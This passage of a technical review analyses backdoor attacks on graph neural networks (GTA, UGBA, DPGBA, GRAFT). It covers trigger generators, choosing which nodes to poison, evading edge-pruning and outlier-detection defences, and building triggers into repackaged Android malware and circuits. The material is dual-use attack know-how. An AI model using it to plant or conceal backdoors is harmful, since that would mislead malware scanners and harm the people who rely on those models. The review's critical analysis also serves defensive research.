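Here $X_v$ contains the features of the trigger's nodes, and $A_v$ contains a score for each possible edge between them. OGB-arxiv, a citation network, has 128 features per node, so for a three-node trigger the generator turns 128 numbers into 384 features and a 3 × 3 table of edge scores. Its hidden layers have 32 units.

The generator's only input is the target's own features. In a citation graph, two papers with identical features therefore get identical triggers, even if one has a single citation and the other a thousand. GTA's attention network also uses the target's surroundings, but using only features lets the attacker compute a trigger for a new target without observing its connections.

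For the edges, Dai and colleagues use the same rounding trick as *GraphBackdoor*, with scores of 0 or 1 in the forward pass to make predictions and continuous scores in the backward pass to compute gradients. The gradient is only a rough guide, because it measures the effect of strengthening an edge slightly, while the edge must be either added or left out. For example, if a node has the feature 2, a possible neighbour has the feature 12, and the edge between them has weight $a$, a weighted average gives the node $(2 + 12a)/(1 + a)$. The slope at $a = 0$ is 10, which suggests that adding the edge would raise the value by 10. Adding it actually raises the value from 2 to 7, so the gradient has the right sign but is twice the true increase.

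The trigger joins its target through one edge, so the other trigger nodes can influence the target only through edges inside the trigger. Dai and colleagues varied the trigger's size on OGB-arxiv, which gives some evidence of how much these internal edges matter. A single node, which has no internal edges, succeeded 83.0% of the time. Two nodes reached 98.9%, and triggers of three to five nodes did no better, although the paper describes success as rising with size. Features alone therefore account for most of the attack's success on this graph. The gain from the second node doesn't show that learning the edges helps, because a second node also adds features.

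### Five surrogate updates, then one for the generator

Training the surrogate to the end after every change to the generator would be slow. UGBA takes five gradient steps instead, with the generator fixed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_s \nabla_\theta L_s(\theta, \omega)$$

It then updates the generator once, with the surrogate fixed:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha_g \nabla_\omega \big(L_g(\bar\theta, \omega) + \beta L_c(\omega)\big)$$

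The bar over $\theta$ means that the surrogate's weights are held constant when computing the gradient. $L_c$ penalises triggers that differ too much from the nodes they attach to, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The step sizes are $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_g$.

As in *GraphBackdoor*, the generator's update alone would amount to an evasion attack, and the backdoor comes from the training steps of the model.

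The whole process is fast. Running 200 epochs on one A6000 graphics card, UGBA took 18.3 seconds on Flickr, a graph of 89,250 images, and 41.8 seconds on OGB-arxiv. An attacker can therefore test the attack many times with different settings before releasing any poisoned data.

The surrogate's training still differs from the victim's. Dai and colleagues initialise the surrogate once and keep training it as the triggers change, so it learns from a long series of triggers. The victim model starts from scratch and sees only the final set. GTA's periodic full retraining corrects a similar drift, but UGBA has no such step. The difference is probably small if the generator has almost stopped changing by the end.

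### What the first-order approximation leaves out

The exact gradient for the generator has two terms, as it does in GTA:

$$\frac{d}{d\omega} L_g(\theta^*(\omega), \omega) = \nabla_\omega L_g + \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L_g$$

The first term measures the trigger's effect as an input, and the second measures its effect as training data. The update in UGBA keeps only the first term, which avoids the second derivatives in the other. Dai and colleagues therefore call it a first-order approximation, a name they take from work on meta-learning (training models to learn new tasks quickly).

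GTA's look-ahead gradient keeps an estimate of the second term, based on one training step. Setting the size of that step to zero gives the same kind of gradient as UGBA's.

A small example shows the difference. Let the trigger be a single number $t$, its strength, and let the model have one weight $w$, so that a triggered node gets the score $wt$ for the target class. The attacker wants a score of 1:

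$$L_g = \tfrac{1}{2}(wt - 1)^2, \qquad L_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(wt - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

The extra term in $L_s$ stands for the clean data, on which a large $w$ would cause mistakes.

When $t = 0.5$ and $w = 0$, the model ignores the trigger. The first-order gradient with respect to $t$ is $w(wt - 1) = 0$, so it gives the attacker no direction. Training the surrogate for one step of size 0.5 moves $w$ to 0.25. The gradient then becomes $0.25 \times (0.125 - 1) \approx -0.22$, so the attacker should make the trigger stronger. The surrogate therefore has to learn something about the triggers before the generator can improve them.

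The look-ahead gradient for the same step is about −0.44, twice the first-order gradient. A stronger trigger raises the score directly and also lengthens the surrogate's step, because $w$ moves to $0.5t$. The first-order gradient leaves out the second effect.

If the surrogate instead trains to convergence each time, it reaches $w = t/(1 + t^2)$. The gradients at three trigger strengths are then as follows.

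| Trigger strength $t$ | Trained weight $w$ | First-order gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.32 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

The first-order gradient understates the benefit of strengthening a weak trigger, because the model comes to rely on the trigger more as it gets stronger. Once the trigger is strong, the gradient overstates the benefit, because the model can reach nearly the same score with a smaller weight. Both gradients point in the same direction here, but this isn't guaranteed in a real network.

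Dai and colleagues did not test how much the approximation weakens the attack. Their ablations test the choice of nodes and the similarity loss, removing one component at a time. UGBA's high success rates show that the approximation works well enough on these graphs, but a look-ahead might find triggers that need fewer poisoned nodes, since its extra term measures how well training on a trigger implants the backdoor.

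*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, keeps the two-layer surrogate, the first-order update and the same kind of generator. It adds a loss that pulls the embeddings of triggered nodes towards one another and towards the target class, so that the victim's model will memorise the triggers more easily. This hand-designed loss restores some of the information that the first-order gradient discards.

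### Choosing which nodes to poison

The attacker must also choose which few nodes to poison. If they are chosen at random, several may be near-duplicates from which the victim's model learns the same thing. Dai and colleagues look for nodes that are typical of their surroundings and different from one another, because they expect a trigger that works on typical nodes to work on most others.

They first train a GCN on the genuine labels and take the embeddings of the unlabelled nodes. The attacker thus adds labels to nodes that had none and doesn't have to overwrite genuine ones. For each class except the target class, they gather the nodes that the GCN assigns to it and divide them into $K$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a set of centres. A node $v$ with embedding $h_v$, in a cluster with centre $c$, gets the score

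$$m(v) = \|h_v - c\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the node's number of edges and $\lambda$ sets how much that number counts. With $C$ classes and a budget of $\Delta_P$ nodes, each cluster contributes $\Delta_P / ((C-1)K)$ of them. On OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, a budget of 160 allows about four nodes per class. On Cora, a small citation network with seven classes, a budget of 10 doesn't even stretch to two.

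The degree term makes the attack harder to notice. The node closest to a centre may have many neighbours, and Dai and colleagues argue that a false label on such a node would also affect its neighbours and lower clean accuracy. A trigger also has less influence on a node with many neighbours. If a node averages its own vector with those of its neighbours, one trigger node accounts for a quarter of the average when the node has two other neighbours, but only a fiftieth when it has 48.

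The paper contains a contradiction at this point. Both parts of the score are penalties, so the best nodes should have the lowest scores, yet the text says to take the highest, and the description of the algorithm in the appendix repeats this. Consider a cluster of four nodes, with $\lambda = 0.1$:

| Node | Distance to centre | Degree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 30 | 3.2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 |
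| R | 2.0 | 3 | 2.3 |
| S | 2.5 | 40 | 6.5 |

Q, which is typical and has few neighbours, has the lowest score. S has the highest, but it is the least typical and best-connected node, so it is the worst choice by both of the paper's criteria. "Highest" is almost certainly a mistake for "lowest", or the formula is missing a minus sign. Dai and colleagues include the selected nodes for each dataset in their code release, so anyone reproducing the attack can compute those nodes' distances and degrees to check which rule produced them.

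In an ablation on Pubmed (another citation network) and OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues replaced their selection method with random selection and retuned the settings. Success rates were lower and varied much more from run to run. This supports their theory about typical nodes if the attack used the lowest scores, but if it used the highest, the result would suggest that atypical, well-connected nodes work better as poisoned nodes. Either way, the ablation can't show whether the clustering or the degree term is responsible, because it replaces the whole procedure.

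Dai and colleagues also compare UGBA with GBAST, an earlier attack that poisons nodes with high degree and short paths to the rest of the graph. On Pubmed, UGBA succeeded 96.3% of the time and GBAST 55.1%. They credit the clustering, but this is weaker evidence than their other comparison because it tests two complete attacks, and the triggers may explain as much of the gap as the choice of nodes.

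The attack can also work without careful node selection. Zhang, Lin and colleagues poison randomly chosen nodes and instead weight the generator's loss, so that nodes where the trigger still fails on the surrogate count up to 2.7 times as much as nodes the surrogate already misclassifies with confidence. However, they also poison more nodes, 565 on OGB-arxiv instead of 160.

### How small is a budget of 160 nodes?

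The 160 poisoned nodes are just under 0.1% of OGB-arxiv's 169,343 nodes, but this percentage understates the attacker's share of the labels. Most nodes have no label and contribute nothing directly to the victim's loss. Dai and colleagues set aside 20% of the nodes for testing and give genuine labels to 10%. If that means 10% of the full dataset, there are about 16,900 labelled nodes, and the attacker adds roughly one false label for every hundred genuine ones. If it means 10% of the remaining training graph, the ratio is 1.2 per hundred. The table gives this ratio for all four datasets, using the first reading.

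| Dataset | Nodes | Poisoned nodes | Share of all nodes | False labels per 100 genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 0.37% | 3.7 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 40 | 0.20% | 2.0 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 80 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 160 | 0.09% | 0.9 |

All the false labels also go to one class. If the 40 classes of OGB-arxiv were equally large, the target class would have about 420 genuine labels, and the 160 false ones would make up more than a quarter of its labels. The classes differ in size, so the true share may be quite different, but a defender who checks the labels one class at a time faces an anomaly much larger than 0.1%.

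The budget does not count the nodes in the triggers. With three nodes per trigger, the attacker adds 480 nodes to the training graph, and three more for every node attacked later. On a social network, each added node could be a fake account that the attacker has to create and maintain.

### What "GTA" means in later papers

Dai and colleagues built a data-poisoning version of GTA as a baseline, which keeps little of the attack that Xi and colleagues designed for node classification. In this version, the attacker poisons randomly chosen nodes and trains a generator against a two-layer GCN surrogate, using only the attack loss.

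| | GTA as published | GTA as a poisoning baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The model's weights | The training data |
| Model used to train the generator | The one the victim will use | A surrogate |
| Placement of the trigger | Replaces a region of the graph | New nodes attached to the target |
| Nodes to misclassify | All unlabelled nodes within $K$ edges | The target node |
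| Nodes under attack | Present during training | Added later |
| Usual trigger size | 6 nodes | 3 nodes |

The GTA baseline is closer to UGBA than to the original GTA. In one ablation, Dai and colleagues remove both the node selection and the similarity loss from UGBA, and the remaining attack fits their description of GTA. Comparing UGBA with the baseline therefore tests those two additions.

Later papers also use the name this way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also run GTA with a two-layer GCN surrogate. *Attack by Yourself* (2024) describes GTA as a source of node-specific triggers for node classification, although Xi and colleagues used five of their seven datasets for graph classification. The change matters when a paper reports that a defence stops GTA, because removing suspicious nodes from the training graph can defeat the poisoning version but does not protect someone who downloads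 a model that already contains the backdoor.

The poisoning version of GTA also varies between papers. When the victim trained GraphSAGE, the model of Hamilton and colleagues, on OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues measured a success rate of 82.7% for GTA with 800 poisoned nodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report 99.6% with only 565, so something other than the budget must have changed. On Flickr, both papers report exactly the same GTA success rates and standard deviations on all three victim architectures, including an unusual 66.2% ± 34.9, but one states a budget of 80 nodes and the other 160. The later paper most likely reused the earlier results, in which case its Flickr comparison gives GTA half as many poisoned nodes as the new attack.

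## How are generated triggers made to resemble clean data?

If a generator is trained only to make a surrogate model misclassify, the nodes it produces need not resemble real ones, and a defender may be able to remove its triggers with a simple filter. Dai and colleagues showed this on OGB-arxiv with their data-poisoning version of GTA. They poisoned 2,400 nodes, trained GraphSAGE as the victim, and measured an attack success rate of 94.8%. When they deleted the 10% of edges whose endpoints were least alike, the rate fell to 1.4%.

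UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) is designed to survive defences that prune edges between dissimilar nodes, so it penalises triggers that differ from the nodes they attach to. A later attack, DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), instead trains its generator against a detector that is trained to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones.

### Why deleting dissimilar edges works

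Dai and colleagues measure how alike two nodes $u$ and $v$ are by their cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(u, v)$, the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors.

Real graphs tend to show homophily, meaning that connected nodes have similar features or labels. A paper usually cites others on related topics, so most genuine edges in a citation network connect fairly similar nodes. GTA's generator does not account for this, and its triggers often have little in common with the nodes they attach to. Because a single edge connects each trigger to its target, deleting that edge disconnects the whole trigger.

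Random triggers have the same weakness. SBA-Samp copies trigger features from real nodes, so each trigger node looks realistic on its own, but its features are unrelated to those of the node it attaches to. Pruning cut the attack's success rate from 61.0% to 8.9%.

Dai and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of every deleted edge. This removes many of the attacker's false labels, and GTA's success rate fell to 0.04%.

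The filter is imprecise. It lowered accuracy on a clean OGB-arxiv graph from 65.5% to 62.2%, though Dai and colleagues call its effect on accuracy negligible. On the same dataset, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* that the filter caught all of GTA's triggers, but only about one in 500 of the nodes it flagged was a trigger.

### UGBA's penalty for dissimilar edges

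Let $E_v$ contain the edge that attaches a trigger to node $v$ and the edges inside that trigger. The penalty in UGBA's generator loss is

$$L_c = \sum_{v \in V}\ \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\big(0,\ T - \mathrm{sim}(j, k)\big)$$

where $T$ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. This is a hinge loss, which is zero on one side of a threshold and rises steadily on the other. If $T$ is 0.5 and a trigger's three edges have similarities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, their penalties are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Raising the first edge to 0.9 would gain nothing, so once an edge clears the threshold, the generator can use its remaining freedom to make the attack stronger. Like UGBA's attack loss, the penalty covers every node in the training graph.

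The attacker can see the training graph, so they can estimate where a 10% cut would fall. The table compares these cut-offs with the values of $T$ in UGBA and gives success rates averaged over three victim architectures.

| Dataset | Pruning cut-off | UGBA's $T$ | GTA, no defence | GTA, pruned | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
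| Pubmed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Flickr | 0.4 | 0.5 | 88.6% | 0% | 97.4% | 90.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75.0% | 0.01% | 96.6% | 93.1% |

Pruning barely affects UGBA. Even when the defender also discards labels, UGBA succeeds at least 90.9% of the time on every dataset. GTA's remaining success on Pubmed drops to 22.0% under that stricter defence, and even this probably overstates the backdoor's effect. The target class holds 20.8% of Pubmed's nodes, according to *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, so a model with no backdoor would produce a similar figure if the test nodes include that class.

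Two further experiments suggest that UGBA needs the penalty to survive the defences. Without it, UGBA did much worse against the stricter defence. Dai and colleagues then varied $T$ and found that, for the attack to survive, it had to exceed 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, which are roughly the defender's cut-offs.

The margin is small on some graphs, such as OGB-arxiv, where $T$ equals the approximate cut-off. A defender who deleted slightly more edges there might catch many triggers, but would also remove more genuine edges. UGBA's success under pruning was also unstable on Flickr with a graph attention network as the victim, where it averaged 72.2% with a standard deviation of 27.5 points.

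### What cosine similarity misses

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose a target has the features (1, 0) and the attacker attaches a trigger node with the features (50, 5). Their similarity is

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{50^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.995$$

which would pass any of the cut-offs above, although the trigger's first feature is 50 times as large as the target's.

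The size of a trigger's features matters because message passing adds features together. If the target has two other neighbours, both with the features (1, 0), averaging their features with those of the target and the trigger gives (13.25, 1.25). A trigger with the features (1, 0.1) has the same cosine similarity but gives an average of (1, 0.025), almost the same as without a trigger. Scaling up a trigger's features moves the target further without changing UGBA's penalty on the attaching edge, so training can push the features to extreme values.

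Zhang, Lin and colleagues plotted the features of Pubmed's nodes in two dimensions, along with the triggers of each attack. The triggers of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the real nodes.

### Removing outliers

An outlier detector flags nodes that are unusual for the whole graph, regardless of what they are attached to. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used DOMINANT, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Because it learns from the whole graph, it reconstructs common kinds of node well and rare ones badly. A large reconstruction error in a node's features or connections therefore marks it as an outlier.

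They trained the detector DOMINANT on the poisoned graph and deleted the 3% of nodes with the largest errors before training the victim. On Pubmed, this removes about 480 of the training graph's 15,900 nodes, so the deletions could include all 120 trigger nodes. At test time, they used the same detector and deleted any node whose error exceeded the same threshold.

| Attack on Pubmed | No defence | Outliers removed |
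|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 30.4% | 29.6% |
| SBA-Gen | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| GTA | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 92.3% | 0.0% |

The filter eliminated both learned attacks and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It had little effect on the random triggers, whose features come from real nodes or from a distribution fitted to them, but these were weak even without the filter.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues report a 0% attack success rate on all four of their datasets and all three architectures, with no variation between runs. This is lower than one would expect from removing triggers, because clean models also misclassify some nodes. When Liu and colleagues used their own defence to remove GTA's triggers from Cora, the victim model still put 5.8% of the attacked nodes in the target class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues may have counted an attack as a failure whenever the filter deleted its trigger.

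The result also depends on filtering at test time. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* reports that when outlier detection was applied only during training, UGBA still succeeded 57.4% of the time on Cora and 52.3% on Pubmed, and GTA's success rate did not drop on either dataset. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the success rates of both attacks fell below 2%.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest why the smaller graphs differ. On Cora, their training-time filter found every trigger node that GTA and UGBA had attached to a target, yet both attacks still succeeded 100% of the time. A model trained without the triggers could hardly have learned a backdoor from them, so the triggers probably worked as evasion attacks, with features extreme enough to change the model's predictions without a backdoor. In that case, a defender has to filter incoming nodes as well as the training data.

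### Training the generator against a detector

In DPGBA, Zhang, Lin and colleagues add a third network, a detector, to the generator and surrogate. For each node, the detector $d_\psi$ outputs the probability that the node is real. The generator, with parameters $\omega$, and the detector, with parameters $\psi$, train against each other:

$$\min_\omega \max_\psi \ L_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log d_\psi(v) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - d_\psi(g)\big)$$

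The first sum covers a set of real nodes $V_s$, and the second covers the generated triggers. If the detector gives one real node a probability of 0.9 and one trigger a probability of 0.2, the value is log 0.9 + log 0.8 ≈ −0.33. The generator is trained to lower this value. If it changes the trigger so that the detector gives it 0.6, the value falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4 ≈ −1.02. The detector then trains on the new triggers and finds other differences, which raises the value again. This design is a generative adversarial network, a method originally used to generate realistic images.

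Each round updates the detector 20 times and the surrogate once, then updates the generator once, so the generator always trains against a detector that has had time to adapt to its latest triggers. This adds a modest amount of training time. On OGB-arxiv, training took 60.6 seconds, about 19 seconds longer than UGBA.

The choice of $V_s$ matters because real graphs contain outliers of their own. If the detector learned to treat these as real, the generator could pass by imitating them, and an outlier filter would then remove its triggers together with the genuine outliers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore run an autoencoder on the clean graph first, and keep only the nodes whose reconstruction error $e$ satisfies

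$$e < \mu + \gamma\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean error and $\delta$ the standard deviation. They set $\gamma$ to 1 for Cora and 0.01 for the other datasets. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit would be 2.5 on Cora but 2.005 elsewhere, so on the larger graphs the detector sees almost no real node with an above-average error.

This selection uses the autoencoder DOMINANT, which later also serves as the defence. The generator therefore learns to imitate nodes that DOMINANT reconstructs well. An attacker who expected a different kind of filter would presumably need to select nodes differently.

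### Keeping ordinary-looking triggers effective

Making triggers look ordinary removes the extreme features that helped the victim model learn them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that DPGBA was less successful than GTA and UGBA with the detector alone, so they changed the generator's other losses to compensate.

Their alignment loss acts on the surrogate's embeddings. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of node $i$ with its trigger attached, $z_j$ that of a clean node from the target class, $z_k$ that of a clean node from another class, and $S$ the cosine similarity. The loss is

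$$L_E = -\sum_{i,\,i'} S(z_i, z_{i'}) \;-\; \sum_{i,\,j} \log \frac{S(z_i, z_j)}{S(z_i, z_j) + \sum_k S(z_i, z_k)}$$

The first sum rewards triggers that give different targets similar embeddings in the surrogate. Because the targets vary, a trigger can do this only by dominating its target's embedding. The second sum moves that shared embedding towards the target class and away from the others. If a triggered node has a similarity of 0.5 to one target-class node and to each of two nodes from other classes, the fraction is 0.5/1.5 and its contribution to the loss is 1.10. If a better trigger changes the similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the fraction is 0.9/1.1 and the contribution falls to 0.20.

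The printed formula works only if the similarities are positive. Cosine similarity can be negative, which may leave the logarithm undefined. Contrastive losses of this type usually avoid this by taking the exponential of each similarity first. Anyone reimplementing DPGBA from the paper may want to check how the code handles it.

The attack loss weights each node by $w_i = e^{-p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the target class when node $i$ carries its trigger. The weight is 0.90 when $p_i = 0.1$ and 0.41 when $p_i = 0.9$.

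With $L_T$ for this weighted attack loss, the generator minimises

$$L_T + \alpha L_D + \beta L_E$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance how ordinary the triggers look against how effective they are. On Flickr, raising $\alpha$ made the attack less successful without a defence. When the defender removed outliers, however, the attack needed an $\alpha$ of at least 1 and worked best with $\beta$ close to $\alpha$.

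### Does DPGBA pass the outlier filter?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues averaged their main results over the same three architectures as Dai and colleagues. With outliers removed, GTA and UGBA scored 0% on every dataset, while DPGBA lost less than three points.

| Dataset | GTA, no defence | UGBA, no defence | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
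| Pubmed | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% | 92.4% |

On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's triggers had reconstruction errors close to the average for real nodes, so a filter that deletes only the nodes with the largest errors would leave them in place.

Because DOMINANT also influenced the generator's training, results for other detectors are more informative. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested five others with a GCN as the victim model, and DPGBA's success rate stayed between 90.9% and 98.6%. None of the five was much more effective than DOMINANT on any dataset. However, four of them also build on autoencoders, so these tests cover a narrower range of methods than five unrelated detectors would.

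The 94.8% success rate that Zhang, Lin and colleagues report for DPGBA on Flickr may have little to do with the trigger. When Liu and colleagues reran the attack on Flickr with the original paper's settings, it succeeded 87.1% of the time. After they removed nearly all the triggers, the victim model still put 86.1% of the attacked nodes in the target class, which means it was assigning most nodes to that class anyway. If Zhang, Lin and colleagues used the same target class, their 94.8% is only slightly above what a clean model would give. However, their own table lists a 0% success rate for SBA on Flickr, which suggests that a clean model would give a lower rate, unless the SBA runs had a different target class.

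Zhang, Lin and colleagues also removed parts of DPGBA and retuned the rest, on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. Without the detector, the attack did about as well as the full version when there was no defence, but the outlier filter eliminated almost all of its triggers. Without the alignment loss, the attack was less successful both with and without the filter. The detector therefore gets the triggers past the filter, and the alignment loss recovers some of the attack strength lost in doing so.

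These ablations don't test the two halves of the alignment loss separately. They also don't show whether the attack needs the weights on difficult nodes, or whether it needs the selection of typical nodes for the detector.

### Testing each attack against the other filter

UGBA's penalty compares the two ends of each trigger edge but doesn't measure whether either end is normal for the graph. DPGBA's detector learns what the graph's nodes typically look like, but nothing in its loss requires a trigger to resemble its target. Suppose half of a graph's nodes have features near (1, 0) and the other half near (0, 1). A trigger node with features (0, 1) is typical, but if the attacker attaches it to a node with features (1, 0), the edge has a cosine similarity of 0 and pruning will delete it.

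Each paper mainly tested its attack against the type of filter the attack was built to pass. Dai and colleagues tested UGBA against pruning and two GNNs designed to resist attacks, one of which also filters edges by similarity. They did not test it against an outlier detector.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested DPGBA against pruning, where it succeeded between 88.6% and 94.7% of the time, slightly less often than UGBA on each dataset. For this test, however, they added UGBA's similarity penalty to the generator's loss. DPGBA's outlier detection results in the same table exactly match those of the version without the penalty on all four datasets. The table therefore probably combines results from two differently trained generators, and it does not show that either could pass both filters.

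Liu and colleagues' rerun is a better test of ordinary DPGBA triggers against a defender who prunes edges both in training and at test time. The attack's success rate fell to 20.0% on Cora, 47.4% on Pubmed and 10.7% on OGB-arxiv. It stayed at 94.2% on Flickr, where the baseline makes the number hard to interpret. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, DPGBA kept a success rate above 90% on all four datasets, but that study pruned only the training graph, so the two results may be compatible.

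An attacker could try to satisfy both constraints at once. Liu and colleagues did this by combining UGBA and DPGBA, and the mixed attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on Cora, Citeseer (another citation network) and Pubmed, whether they pruned edges or removed outliers. This evidence is weaker than the success rates make it look, because they removed outliers only during training, which had not stopped GTA or UGBA on Cora either. Some of the mixed attack's results, including its success under outlier detection on Cora and Citeseer, are also identical to those they list for DPGBA alone.

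### Triggers that look like one another

Both constraints apply to each trigger separately, so neither limits how much the triggers resemble one another. An attacker could poison 160 nodes with identical copies of one ordinary node and still satisfy both constraints.

Liu and colleagues measured how similar the triggers were by averaging the cosine similarity of each trigger node attached to a target to all the others. On Cora, the feature vectors were nearly identical within GTA's triggers and within DPGBA's, even though the generators compute a new trigger for every target. UGBA's triggers varied more, perhaps because each has to resemble its own target, but they were still much more alike than real nodes are. The structure was also repetitive. On Pubmed, every DPGBA trigger node attached to a target had exactly three edges.

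DPGBA's alignment loss may lead its generator to produce identical triggers, since they are an easy way to make different targets look alike. The loss can't be the whole explanation, because GTA has no such loss and its triggers also collapsed into near-identical ones.

Repeated features can even help triggers pass an outlier filter. Liu and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained on a poisoned graph sees these features many times and may learn to reconstruct them well. A later defence, in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, uses this to detect triggers. It hides a node's features, predicts them from the node's surroundings, and flags the node if the prediction is unusually good. Using this score alone on OGB-arxiv, the defence found 86.6% of DPGBA's trigger nodes, and 99.8% of the nodes it flagged were triggers.

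## Can a generated trigger be realised in a real program, molecule or network?

A trigger can pass every filter and still not correspond to any real program, molecule or network. When researchers edit a benchmark graph in memory, they can join any two nodes and give them any features. An attacker who wants to get malware past a scanner has to submit an app, and the scanner builds the graph from it. The app must therefore produce a graph that contains the trigger, and it must still run and carry out its malicious function.

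Let $\pi$ be the process that turns an object $x$ into a graph. The attacker needs another object $x'$ such that $\pi(x') = \pi(x) \oplus g$, and $x'$ must keep the properties that made $x$ useful. Xi and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce this requirement. If it can be written as a differentiable function of the graph, the attacker can add it to the generator's loss as a penalty. Otherwise, the attacker can restrict the trigger to edits that are always safe. For some objects, the graph doesn't show whether the requirement holds. For example, the tree structure of a malicious PDF doesn't show whether its network code still works. For these cases, they propose using trial and error to learn which edits work, but this would mean rebuilding GTA around reinforcement learning. They tested only the restriction to safe edits.

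### Android apps

The test used 211 benign and malicious apps from AndroZoo, a research collection. Their call graphs averaged about 5,700 nodes, each a method (a named block of code). Xi and colleagues extracted each call graph with Soot, a program-analysis tool, inserted the trigger, and used Soot again to rebuild an installable app from the result.

The attacker could make two kinds of change. The first was to add calls that have no effect, as long as each new call started in an external method, which the attacker controls, and led to another external method or to an internal one that only reads data. All the original calls stayed. The second was to raise 15 of each method's 40 features. These features count how often the method uses particular instructions, so adding those instructions raises them.

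Xi and colleagues define a mask in which a 1 marks a permitted new call, but in their appendix a 1 means that an entry must stay unchanged. Combining the two definitions would block the safe calls and allow the unsafe ones, so a reimplementation should follow the description in words.

In one setting, node features recorded only which important system functions a method represented, and the attacker could change only calls. In the other, the attacker could change both calls and features.

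| Changes | Success with limits | Success without limits | Accuracy lost with limits | Accuracy lost without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 94.3% | 97.2% | 0.9 points | 0.0 points |
| Calls and features | 96.2% | 100% | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |

The limits lowered the attack's success rate by only three or four percentage points, but these differences come from very few apps. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of apps out of 106, half the dataset, so the limits probably changed the outcome for three apps in one setting and four in the other. If all 106 apps carried triggers, about half already belonged to the target class, so the success rates would overstate the attack's effectiveness.

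Xi and colleagues also checked the repackaged apps by hand. They installed the apps on an Android device, tested their functions, and ran Soot again to confirm that the added calls were still there. They also triggered the methods containing those calls while watching for crashes and warnings in the system logs. All the changes passed. They don't say whether the functional test covered the malware's malicious behaviour, which is what an attacker most needs to preserve.

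They concede that someone who decompiles an app (turns it back into readable code) might find and remove the calls that do nothing. A scanner that removed these calls before building the graph would also remove the trigger's new edges, and they did not test the attack against such a scanner. Still, this study produced working programs, while the experiments on UGBA and DPGBA changed only benchmark graphs.

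### Circuits

Chip designers can use GNNs to look for pirated designs and hardware Trojans, which are malicious additions to a circuit. In the circuit's graph, the nodes are logic gates and the edges are the signals between them. An attacker who adds gates must leave the circuit's function unchanged, so *PoisonedGNN* (2023), the first backdoor attack on these models, could not use random subgraphs as triggers.

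A trigger can be built into a real circuit by adding logic that doesn't change the circuit's output. In *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* (2023), the trigger is a chain of inversions. Each inversion swaps 0 and 1, so an even number of them has no effect. *GRAFT* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2026) instead adds multiplexers, components that pass on one of their inputs. If all the inputs carry the same signal, the choice makes no difference. *GRAFT* reports success rates of up to 100%.

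These triggers preserve a circuit's function by design, but no generator produced them. In GRAFT, the attacker picks a small pattern for the whole dataset and adapts only its placement. Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao consider generated triggers impractical for circuits because nothing guarantees that the circuit will still work. Restricting a generator to safe edits, as in the Android study, might overcome this problem. But the added logic would have the same weakness as the empty calls, because ordinary circuit-optimisation software can remove a multiplexer whose inputs are identical.

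### Fingerprints and molecules

Xi and colleagues say an attacker may be unable to realise a trigger in fingerprints, molecules and social networks. Four of the seven datasets in their study are of these kinds.

A fingerprint graph describes the shape of a print, and people can't easily change their fingers to match an edited graph. High success rates on the Fingerprint dataset show that a model can learn the trigger, but no one has produced a print that contains it.

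Xi and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify that a compound exists for a given molecular graph. Some errors are easy to find, though. A neutral oxygen atom normally forms two bonds, so if a generator joins it to a third atom, the resulting molecule is impossible and chemistry software rejects it on loading.

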